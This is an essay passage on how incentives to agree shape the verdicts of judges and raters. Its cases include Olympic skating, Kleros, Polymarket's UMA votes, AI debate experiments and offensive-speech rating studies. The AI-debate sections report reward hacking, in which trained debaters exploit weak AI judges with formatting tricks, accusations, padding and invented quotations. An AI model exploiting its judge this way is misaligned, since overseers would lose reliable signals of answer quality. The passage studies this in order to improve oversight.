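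It is also unclear who was punishing the outliers. Cheng and Gonzalez summarize Lee's hypothesis as saying that national federations don't reappoint judges whose scores deviate widely from the others'. Yet Zitzewitz had found earlier that federations tended to pick the judges with the largest past biases towards their own country's skaters. Both could be true if federations prefer judges who agree with the panel about all skaters except those from their own country.

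### When pressure to agree reduces favoritism

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a French couple won the ice dance with 225.82 points, ahead of an American couple with 224.39. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reports that the French judge favored the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without that judge's scores. The International Skating Union (ISU) replied that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the result.

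Nobody has established that the French judge was unfair. But a judge who gives unusual scores may be biased, careless, or unusually perceptive, and if nobody ever questioned those scores, the sport would have no protection against favoritism.

Freestyle skiing provides some evidence that the protection can work. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each halfpipe run, and their scores were simply averaged. From then on there were usually six judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted. The published results showed the discarded scores crossed out, so anyone could see which judges gave them. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

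Before the change, judges scored athletes from their own country higher than the other judges on the panel did, by an average of 0.43 points out of 100 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards, they scored them 0.10 points lower in men's events and 0.21 higher in women's. The bias was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant afterwards.

Trimming makes favoritism less effective as well as more embarrassing. Suppose five judges give 90, 90, 91, 92 and 93, and the sixth thinks a compatriot deserves 91. Giving 99 instead would raise a plain average by 1.33 points, from 91.17 to 92.50, but the trimmed mean by only 0.50, from 91.0 to 91.5. The 99 still helps a little because another judge's 93 now counts instead of being discarded as the highest score. We can't tell from the study whether judges were responding to the smaller benefit or to the risk of seeing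 their score crossed out.

Judges' scores for the same run differed about as much as before, and slightly more in men's events. Trimming therefore seems to have removed some favoritism without pushing everyone towards the expected score, which is what a client would want from a check on raters. But trimming was introduced everywhere at once, so other changes in the sport could also have reduced favoritism. For example, from the 2019/20 season, software alerted the head judge to large gaps between scores.

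Hiding judges' names can remove a useful check, though it might also free them to disagree. Skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20% after scores became anonymous, although Zitzewitz could not rule out chance. Before the change, most of that advantage came from higher scores by the other judges, and Zitzewitz suggests that judges may have been trading votes. Judges who have made a deal will agree with each other, so a test that flags only outliers could single out an honest judge who didn't join in.

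*Judging the Judges* (2018) describes a gymnastics system that handles disagreement more carefully. It compares each score's deviation with that judge's usual error, so it takes a smaller deviation to flag a precise judge than an erratic one. A flagged score may be an honest mistake, or it may be right and the other judges wrong. Large disagreements within a panel lead to a careful video review, so officials can check the scores against the performance and not only against each other.

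### How Kleros jurors stake, vote and get paid

On Kleros, a service that resolves disputes online, jurors risk money as well as their standing. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls, and has operated since 2018. Kleros counts more than a thousand cases and more than 760 active jurors in 23 specialized courts. As Oxford Law Blogs (2026) and Kluwer Mediation Blog's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* (2022) explain, a case goes like this:

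1. The parties' dispute becomes a question with two possible answers, such as whether a seller should refund a buyer.
2. People who want to be jurors choose a court and stake the platform's own tokens, which have real value. The more they stake, the more likely the system is to select them.
3. The selected jurors review the evidence and vote.
4. The side with more votes wins. Jurors in the majority share the fees paid by the parties, along with some of the tokens staked by jurors in the minority.

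The parties can then appeal to a larger jury, which may reverse the decision and change who gets paid.

The Kleros white paper refers to an earlier proposal, SchellingCoin, for its basic idea. Under that proposal, named after Thomas Schelling, people who vote with the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the others lose 10%. A juror with 100 coins at stake who thinks the buyer deserves a refund would gain 10 coins by voting for one if most other jurors did the same, and lose 10 if they didn't.

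| Your vote | Most others vote for a refund | Most others vote against |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (your own judgment) | +10 coins | −10 coins |
| No refund | −10 coins | +10 coins |

These payoffs don't depend on the right answer to the dispute. If you believe a refund is right but think there is a 70% chance that most of the others will vote against it, you lose 4 coins on average by voting honestly and gain 4 by voting against the refund.

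A careless juror who votes at random also tends to lose, so Kluwer Mediation Blog describes the payments as an incentive to decide carefully. It advises jurors to consider how another honest, well-informed juror would vote. This is good advice if the other jurors are honest and well informed, but if they are hurried and likely to side with whichever party has the longer submission, the payments reward siding with that party too.

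### The case for voting honestly

Kleros's defenders argue that truth is usually the most obvious focal point, so jurors expect each other to vote for the true answer and have a reason to do the same. When a critic compared the system to Schelling's puzzles, Kleros replied, in a response published in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, that its jurors apply evidence and norms rather than choose arbitrary numbers, so people deliberating independently should be able to recognize the fairer option. Kleros agreed with the critic that focal points depend on the time, the place and the people.

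This is a reasonable defence for a clear case. If a seller never sent the goods and has no excuse, a juror can safely expect the others to vote for a refund. In the norm experiments, people had no trouble agreeing about an equal split of the money. The defence is weaker when honest people reach different conclusions. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post proposing a design for Kleros, assumes that honest jurors in hard cases will reach the "wrong answer" fairly often. It defines a wrong answer as one that an honest majority would not ultimately choose, so its definition of an error still depends on a majority.

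Kleros also relies on appeals. A juror's payment depends on whether the vote matches the final decision after any appeals, so a juror who disagrees with the first majority can still win. In the refund example, the chance that most of the others vote wrongly is 70%. Let *q* be the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision and gets it reversed, and assume that appeals never overturn a right decision. The final decision is then right with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*. Since the gain and loss are both 10 coins, honesty pays better when this probability is above one half, or when *q* is above about 29%.

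Kleros's actual rules make dissent more attractive than this. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* explains that Kleros distributes fees and lost deposits separately for each round. A juror who was the only one in a round to vote for the eventual winner would receive all of that round's fees and lost deposits. Nethermind calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives jurors a good reason to be honest when they think their colleagues are mistaken but expect a later jury to get it right.

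But appeals are expensive, because the number of jurors and the fees grow exponentially with each one. A buyer with a small claim may accept a bad decision because a larger jury would cost more than the refund. Jurors on appeal are also paid for matching each other, so if they find the same misleading argument persuasive, the appeal will confirm the error.

Jurors may also be able to coordinate. The Kleros yellow paper says it is often impossible to guarantee that jurors can't communicate, because people on a blockchain use pseudonyms, although Kluwer Mediation Blog says they can't. The designers again rely on the appeal system to address this.

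We can't judge how well this works from the number of cases decided, because jurors may have decided many of them by guessing how the majority would vote rather than by working out the correct answer. To find out, someone would need to give a sample of old cases to independent experts who earn nothing for agreeing with the jury.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people bet on future events. Someone has to decide what happened before the winners can be paid, and that can be difficult. For disputed bets, Polymarket uses a system called UMA. cryptonewz (2025) explains that anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond, and others can challenge it. If the dispute continues, people who own UMA tokens vote. As on Kleros, voters stake tokens and can lose some of them by voting against the majority. But votes count in proportion to tokens, so a few wealthy holders can cast most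 of the majority's votes.

By March 2025, people had bet $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Between March 24 and 25, the market odds of a deal rose from 9% to 100%, although there was no official agreement, and the bet was then settled as "yes". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large token holder (a "whale") who cast many of the "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

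This case is awkward for the claim that truth is the obvious focal point, because on the critics' account the truth was obvious and the vote still went against it. A large holder can change how it makes sense for others to vote. Suppose one person controls a quarter of the votes and will certainly vote "yes". "No" then needs more than two thirds of the remaining votes to win. Small holders who expect this and want to avoid losing tokens may vote "yes" as well. We don't know how many UMA voters reasoned this way about the minerals deal, since the large holder's votes may have been enough without them.

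The other dispute, in 2025, was over whether an outfit that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn in Europe was a suit. According to DL News, bettors arguing for "yes" said that the media had widely called it a suit and that it had a suit jacket, a collared shirt and suit pants. One UMA community member argued that under the rules, the answer depended on what the media believed about the outfit, not what voters believed. The other side argued that there was no consensus in news reports. The final ruling was "no".

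On the first side's reading, a voter had to predict what other voters would think the media thought, which is close to Keynes's third degree. Voters had no obvious truth to converge on. An appeal to more voters would have faced the same ambiguity, and a clearer definition of "suit" before anyone bet would have helped more.

The sums also gave people a reason to influence the vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* compares the $242 million in bets with the total market value of UMA's tokens, which was $95 million. This somewhat overstates the incentive, because betting volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. But a voter with a large bet can easily gain more from the outcome than they would lose from the penalty for voting with the minority.

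Such conflicts of interest are common. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports the findings of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. In most disputed markets, the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to live Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet they were deciding. There had already been more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket can't override the token holders' decision.

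## Debate judges, in contests and in AI experiments

On Polymarket, people with money at stake argued over how UMA's token holders should vote. In AI debate, a proposed method of training AI models, persuading the judge is the contestants' whole task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested it for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. It works like this:

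1. Two AI models receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
4. Training adjusts the models to make winning more likely.

For example, someone asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each model has a reason to point out what the other left out. Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

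Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". But the models learn from the verdict rather than the instruction, so if the judge picks the side that other judges will probably pick, the models learn to appeal to those other judges. Irving and colleagues also propose training a reward model on the verdicts, because human time is expensive. Any habit the judges have could then affect many debates that no person reads.

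A small experiment in the same paper shows how a debate's outcome can depend on what the judge can't see. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture and revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't prove that a stroke was missing.

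### Judging in debating contests

Competitive debaters already adapt to their judges. In many American school and college leagues, judges publish statements of what they look for, known as paradigms. Debaters read these before a round and can adjust to them, for example by slowing down for a judge who dislikes fast speech.

Judges on a panel may also adapt to each other. In British parliamentary debating, the judges usually confer after the debate and vote if they can't agree. At many tournaments they give feedback on one another, which organizers use to decide who will judge the later rounds. A junior judge might give way to the chair because the chair has a good argument, or to protect their own standing.

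These customs give judges a motive to conform, but we can't tell from the customs alone how often judges act on it. A tournament could investigate by collecting sealed verdicts before the discussion and comparing them with the final ones. If judges gave way more often to a chair who would be assessing them than to one who wouldn't, persuasion alone would be a poor explanation.

Contest judging also differs from what AI debate needs. As Irving and colleagues point out, competitive debaters lose credit if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. In AI debate, exposing one serious flaw is supposed to be enough to win, which keeps debates short. A judge with contest experience might find this unnatural. Contestants also usually can't choose their side, whereas Irving and colleagues would let both models defend the same answer. Most of the experiments below assign sides, so one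 debater always has to defend a wrong answer.

### Experiments with a known answer

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and some short, verified quotations. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

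The researchers paid the judges by the hour regardless of their results, but ranked them on a leaderboard. The score for each debate was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Suppose a judge asks for two more rounds and ends up 80% sure of an answer. The score is −0.42 if that answer is correct and −2.42 if it is wrong. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting exactly how sure they are. Other judges' opinions don't enter into it.

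Because each question had a known answer, the judges had no reason to guess other judges' views, but they sometimes had reason to guess the question author's. Their instructions were to work out which answer the author had marked as correct, and a few questions were ambiguous or had a bad answer key. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated the marked answer as arguable 10% of the time and as wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time. In those cases, a judge could score better by guessing the author's intention than by deciding what the story supported.

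Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection, but with AI debaters. They paid human judges a flat $35 an hour, so accuracy did not affect pay. The judges saw the correct answer after each question during a training week, then got no further feedback. In the main test, checked against the known answers, judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

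Consultancy is easy to beat because the expert is wrong half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared all three methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. They scored the verdicts against the datasets' answer keys. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate helped little or not at all.

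More recent experiments used topics on which people already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy improved by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after consultancies.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

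| Experiment | Judges | Debaters | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | AI | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | AI | 41.3% before debate, 51.3% before consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% |

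The rows aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ. Someone judging a debate about a story can rely on verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues doubt that their results would hold without those quotations. But every row depends on an answer key, which a company using debate on a hard question wouldn't have.

### Judging without a known answer

Khan and colleagues wanted a way to choose judges that would work without an answer key. They cut the pool from 30 to 21 by removing those who agreed least with the consensus and those who wrote poor explanations, rather than selecting for accuracy. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

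That is encouraging only if the consensus is usually right. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, the consensus is right with probability *c*, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

| | Consensus right 95% of the time | Consensus right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who is right 90% of the time | 86% agreement | 42% agreement |
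| Judge who is right 70% of the time | 68% agreement | 46% agreement |

Better judges agree with the consensus more often when it is usually right and less often when it is usually wrong. In the second case, a client who keeps the judges who agree with it most keeps the worse ones. Khan and colleagues chose questions that every careful reader of the story answered correctly. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment started out wrong more often than not, which is closer to the second case.

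This selection problem would arise even if the judges knew nothing about the check. Judges who do know about it also have a reason to change their verdicts. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule rewards honesty, but it would reward judges for predicting their colleagues if *p* were the probability a judge gave to whichever answer one of the judge's colleagues chose. For example, a judge might be 80% sure that Alice is right but expect 70% of colleagues to side with Bob. Ignoring the charge for extra rounds, an honest report of 80% for Alice would score −1.72 on average, while a report of 30% would score −0.88, the best possible average.

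Checking judges against a senior judge has a similar effect, but the judges have only one person to predict, and they can learn that person's preferences from corrections. In debate contests, judges at least state such preferences openly in their paradigms.

Supporters of debate can reply, as Kleros does, that truth is the natural focal point, so a judge who finds Alice convincing will expect colleagues to find her convincing too. That expectation is reasonable when 88% of judges are right, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But at 57.6% accuracy, a judge who has spotted a subtle error can't safely assume that others have too.

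Michael and colleagues note that if people consult a debate system about their own problems, the right answer may depend on their values and goals. For the two goldfish poems, the person who asked for a poem could be the judge. They would have no other raters to match, although the debaters might still talk them into a choice they would later regret.

### From the judge's incentive to the debaters' arguments

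Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge who gains by agreeing with colleagues and expects 45% of them to side with Alice. Alice could give a subtle proof that raises the judge's own confidence in her answer from 40% to 90%. But if the judge thinks most colleagues won't understand the proof, the expected share stays at 45% and the judge votes for Bob. If Alice instead repeats a confident slogan, the judge remains only 40% sure that she is right, but now expects 55% of colleagues to side with her and so votes for her. Training on these votes would reward the slogan and penalize the proof.

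This explanation requires that checking judges by how often they agree with each other changes their verdicts, and that those verdicts change how the models argue. Researchers have tested the second effect in AI debate, mostly with AI judges.

Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive without training them. They had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. As the debaters became more persuasive, the AI judge became more accurate. In consultancy, where a single expert argues to the judge, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, since nobody was there to answer an expert who was wrong. So rewarding persuasion can make a judge more accurate, provided both sides get to argue.

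But the same researchers had to correct for flaws in their AI judge. It preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. With an early set of instructions, it also gave quotations that had failed verification as much weight as genuine ones. Without these corrections, picking the most persuasive version would have favored padding and invented quotations.

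*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters on an AI judge's verdicts. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI model.) Alice gives an answer, Bob responds, and in one version Alice also gets a rebuttal. In one exchange, Alice's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. But with a deliberately weakened judge, adding the rebuttal brought accuracy close to what a stronger judge achieved without it.

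Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), in whose study debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Both results make sense if a judge usually rewards good arguments but sometimes rewards tricks.

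A related paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), uses debate to decide which answers earn a reward. A judge's mistakes can then affect the model that produced the answer as well as the models that debate it.

The first link is less certain. These experiments compared ways of presenting arguments and, in some cases, stronger and weaker judges, but they did not compare judges who gain by being accurate with judges who gain by agreeing. The evidence that such incentives change verdicts comes from other settings, such as the candy game and, less conclusively, figure skating. It is reasonable to expect debate judges to respond similarly, but we don't know how strongly.

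An experiment could test both links together. Researchers could choose questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judges. They could randomly assign the judges to flat pay, a bonus for accuracy or a bonus for agreement, then train separate debaters on each group's verdicts. If the agreement group's debaters relied more on slogans and less on evidence than the others, the judges' incentive would have affected how the models debate.

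### Questions with known answers

One remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the client knows, like the gold questions used to check raters. How many a client needs depends on what happens to the other questions. Suppose a share *g* of questions have known answers, judges can't tell which they are, and a correct verdict on one earns a bonus. On the rest, the same bonus goes to judges who match a colleague. A judge thinks Alice is right with probability *p* and expects a share *q* of colleagues to choose her. Voting for Alice instead of Bob then changes the average payment, measured in bonuses, by

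$$g(2p - 1) + (1 - g)(2q - 1)$$

With *p* at 80% and *q* at 30%, this is positive only if *g* is above 40%, so a few gold questions would not be enough to make this judge vote honestly. If the client stops paying for agreement on the other questions, the second term disappears and any share of gold questions favors honesty. But a very small share gives judges little reason to try hard.

Judges must also be unable to recognize the gold questions, which is hard to ensure if most questions with known answers are easy. A judge could then answer easy questions carefully and guess the senior judge's view on hard ones. Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions before testing them on hard ones, and accuracy held up well. But those judges received flat pay and had no colleague's answers to match, so the result doesn't show that judges would stay careful if they earned a bonus for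 agreement.

### Separate verdicts

Clients can also collect verdicts from several judges who don't confer. Khan and colleagues had four to eight people judge each question under each method. Adding up their verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to 95–98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so part of the gain may have come from averaging out badly argued debates rather than errors in judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, more than any other way of combining judges.

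Conferring seems riskier. In panels of similar judges, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than mistaken ones, even when those with the correct view were more confident. A simple wish to agree can't explain the difference, because it would push both kinds of judge towards the majority. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive. The pattern was reversed in diverse panels, so the makeup of the panel matters too.

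Judges who give separate verdicts can't copy one another, but they can still guess what the others will say. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote and giving better judges more weight. To identify those judges, they mention comparing them with a stronger signal, such as the majority, or giving them independent tests. If judges know that their influence depends on agreeing with the majority, they still have an incentive to guess its verdict. Independent tests avoid this, so they are safer where suitable ones exist.

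### Predicting a more careful verdict

A client could ask judges to guess the verdict of someone better informed, instead of trying to stop them from guessing. The client would pick a small random sample of debates for a slow review and score the original judges by how well they predicted its result. Michael and colleagues describe a related proposal by Hubinger called market making, which trains an AI judge to predict what a person would believe after seeing all the possible arguments, and rewards another model for arguments that change the prediction.

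The incentive can work well if the reviewer is reliable. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that Alice is right, and the reviewer finds the right side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. The chance that the reviewer chooses Alice is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74%, so the judge should still vote for Alice. Under these assumptions, the judge's best guess about the reviewer's choice matches the judge's own opinion whenever the reviewer is right more than half the time. A juror on Kleros who expects a reliable appeal has a similar reason to be honest.

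Judges will learn to follow a reviewer's known bias. If the reviewer nearly always sides with the debater who cites more sources, judges will learn to count sources, and so will the models trained on their verdicts. The review also has to be independent, so the reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict or have to worry about matching somebody else's. The later verdict is worth predicting because the reviewer has extra time and access to the evidence, which a more senior job title alone doesn't provide.

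## Offensive-speech raters asked for their own view and for others'

Predicting a reviewer's verdict can work when the reviewer is reliable and judges know how that reviewer thinks, but raters may mispredict strangers. To measure the error, researchers have to ask people for both their own answers and their guesses about others' answers, then check the guesses against what the others said. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) did this with comments on American political news.

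The study uses "vicarious offense" to mean one person's guess about how offensive someone else would find a comment. The raters were Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Each rater gave a personal view and predicted the views of the other two groups, so every comment had nine viewpoints, three personal and six predicted. For example, one comment said that Donald Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents did not find it offensive.

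The researchers recruited 753 people on Mechanical Turk: 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. In a pilot, 66% of the raters had been Democrats, so the researchers reserved at least six of the 20 rater places on each comment for each group. The 2,310 comments came from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 could be on any subject, 600 contained the word "gun" and 600 contained "abortion". Raters earned a flat 10 cents per comment, whether or not their answers matched anyone else's.

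### How well the groups predicted each other

The table covers the general comments, and each group's view is the majority answer in that group. The last column shows how well the predictors would have done if they had ignored the question and given their own group's view.

| Group predicted | Predictors | Predicted to be offensive | Actually offensive to the group | Kappa between prediction and actual view | Kappa if predictors gave their own view |
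|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Independents | 88% | 82% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 85% | 82% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 85% | 85% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 84% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 80% | 81% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 87% | 81% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The groups predicted fairly well how often the others would take offense, but were often wrong about which comments would offend them. Democrats expected Republicans to object to 80% of the comments, and Republicans objected to 81%. But Democrats identified only about half of the comments that Republicans did not mind.

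Trying to imagine another group's reaction also helped very little. The predictions were never much better than the predictors' own views would have been, and in two of the six cases they were slightly worse. (ChatGPT, playing the part of each group, hardly matched the human predictions at all.)

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the group others understood least. The figures point that way, but with about 1,100 comments, each kappa has a margin of error of nearly ±0.08, so most of the differences between groups could be due to chance. It seems safer to conclude that everyone predicted poorly than to say which party was worst.

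Some of the same researchers later studied agreement within and between groups, both when raters give their own views and when they predict other people's. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) also scored raters with a set of quality measures called CrowdTruth and examined how those scores affected agreement. These scores need careful handling because CrowdTruth rates people largely by how well they agree with others on the same items. A client who drops the low scorers will see agreement rise whether those people were careless or just had unusual views.

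### When raters share a mistaken picture

Democrats and Independents agreed more with each other about what Republicans would find offensive (a kappa of 0.49) than either did with the Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a team of moderators from those two groups would give fairly consistent answers about Republicans that did not reflect what Republicans thought.

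The comments about abortion are a more extreme example. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, the highest between any two sets of human answers in the study's comparison of the three topics. But kappa between these predictions and the Democrats' own answers was −0.05 for the Republicans and 0.00 for the Independents. A client who had only the predictions would have seen good agreement and no sign that the predictions were wrong.

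The kappas near zero may exaggerate the misunderstanding. Kappa can be close to zero when nearly all the answers are the same, and hurried answers also lower it. The typical rater spent 23 minutes on 30 comments, or about 46 seconds on each, giving a personal rating, two predictions and an opinion on whether the comment should stay online. On the gun comments, kappa was between −0.05 and 0.10 for every pair of human viewpoints the study compared. It is hard to believe that Democrats and Independents, who agreed moderately on general politics, had nothing in common on guns, so lopsided or careless answers probably contributed. Neither easily explains the kappa of 0.57, since both would have lowered it.

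Raters can make mistakes through haste or misreading whether they give their own judgment or the answer they expect from others, but an expected answer can also be wrong because the rater has a false idea of other people. Careless mistakes partly cancel out when a client combines many raters' answers, but a false idea that all the raters share does not. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer the looser goldfish poem, and all 100 believe that most people prefer the couplets. If they answer for themselves, the looser poem wins by 60 to 40. If they give the expected answer, the couplets win by 100 to 0, and hiring another 100 raters with the same belief would only make the client more confident in the wrong result.

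### Asking how harmful "others" would find an image

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked a more varied group of people both questions about AI-generated images. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each of 1,000 images, shown with the prompt that had produced it. Raters answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale.

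The table shows how likely a random member of one group was to give a higher score than a random member of another. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women scoring higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters scoring higher than White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Raters aged 18–27 scoring higher than those aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

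In all three comparisons, the gap between groups narrowed when people answered for others. We would expect this if people from different groups have similar ideas about what "others" think. A company trying to find out whether an image bothers some groups more than others would learn less by asking people what others think than by asking for their own view.

Raters also expected others to see more harm than they saw themselves. Since each rater was one of the "others" for everybody else, accurate predictions should have averaged about the same as the personal ratings. Either raters overestimated how sensitive people are, or they took "others" to mean particular people, such as those the image might insult, as the question's wording allows.

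The personal differences were small but consistent enough to affect decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety checks by drawing five ratings from one higher-level group, such as all Black raters, and five from everyone else, then averaging each set and labeling the image safe or unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two panels disagreed in the same direction at least half the time. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panels passed, or about one in 17. The researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary work.

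Group membership is still a weak predictor of one person's answer, as the 57% shows. Agreement across all raters was only 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders, but still often disagreed among themselves.

Experts can disagree consistently too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. On some criteria, agreement was worse than chance, because when one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one. The paper attributes this to different clinical approaches. If the experts had tried to guess the most common rating instead, their scores might have looked more reliable while hiding a disagreement that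 developers should know about.

### When the majority is wrong for the people a comment targets

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) accept that when a question has a clear answer and nearly everyone agrees, the few who disagree were probably not paying attention. They argue that this is a poor assumption for hate speech, because the dissenters may belong to the group a comment attacks. They think members of that group are usually well placed to judge, since they are the most affected and may have relevant experience.

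A majority label can easily hide a minority's view. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a rater pool, all its members find a comment offensive, and nobody else does. If five randomly chosen raters judge the comment, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to the group and less than a 1% chance that at least three do, the number needed for a majority.

Earlier research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that combined labels match White raters' opinions more closely than Black raters', because typical rater pools include too few Black people. Other studies found that less experienced raters were more likely to call a post hate speech, and that people familiar with a community's language made better-informed judgments of gang-related tweets. Raters can therefore disagree because of differences in knowledge as well as values.

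Fleisig and colleagues built a system to find comments on which the targeted group might disagree with the majority:

1. One model reads a comment and predicts which group it targets.
2. Another model predicts how individual raters would score the comment from 0 to 4, using their demographic details and their answers to a short survey about their experiences online.
3. The system combines the two to estimate how raters from the targeted group would score it.

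The second model was trained on social media comments with five raters each. Adding information about the raters reduced its average error in predicting an individual's score from 0.88 to 0.69 points. Its error in predicting the average score among members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Three details alone (race, social media use, and whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem) worked about as well as the full set of demographic details.

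An error of 0.59 is still large on a scale of this length. The first model identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 test comments and was at least partly right for 81. The researchers suggest using the system to decide when to ask more members of a community, but say it can't replace including them in the first place. They did not establish how often the majority is wrong, which depends partly on an ethical judgment about whose opinion should count.

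The system depends on raters giving their own views. If raters from a targeted group expect the majority to find a comment harmless, and rate it harmless to avoid trouble with a reviewer, the data will not show their disagreement. A larger share of such raters or a better model could not recover it.

### How many raters an evaluation needs

A single label also hides how divided people were. Suppose 60% of people would call one comment toxic and 95% would call another one toxic. The majority of a large enough group would label both toxic. But if a company asks five people at random, there is a 32% chance that most of them will say the first comment isn't toxic, compared with about 0.1% for the second.

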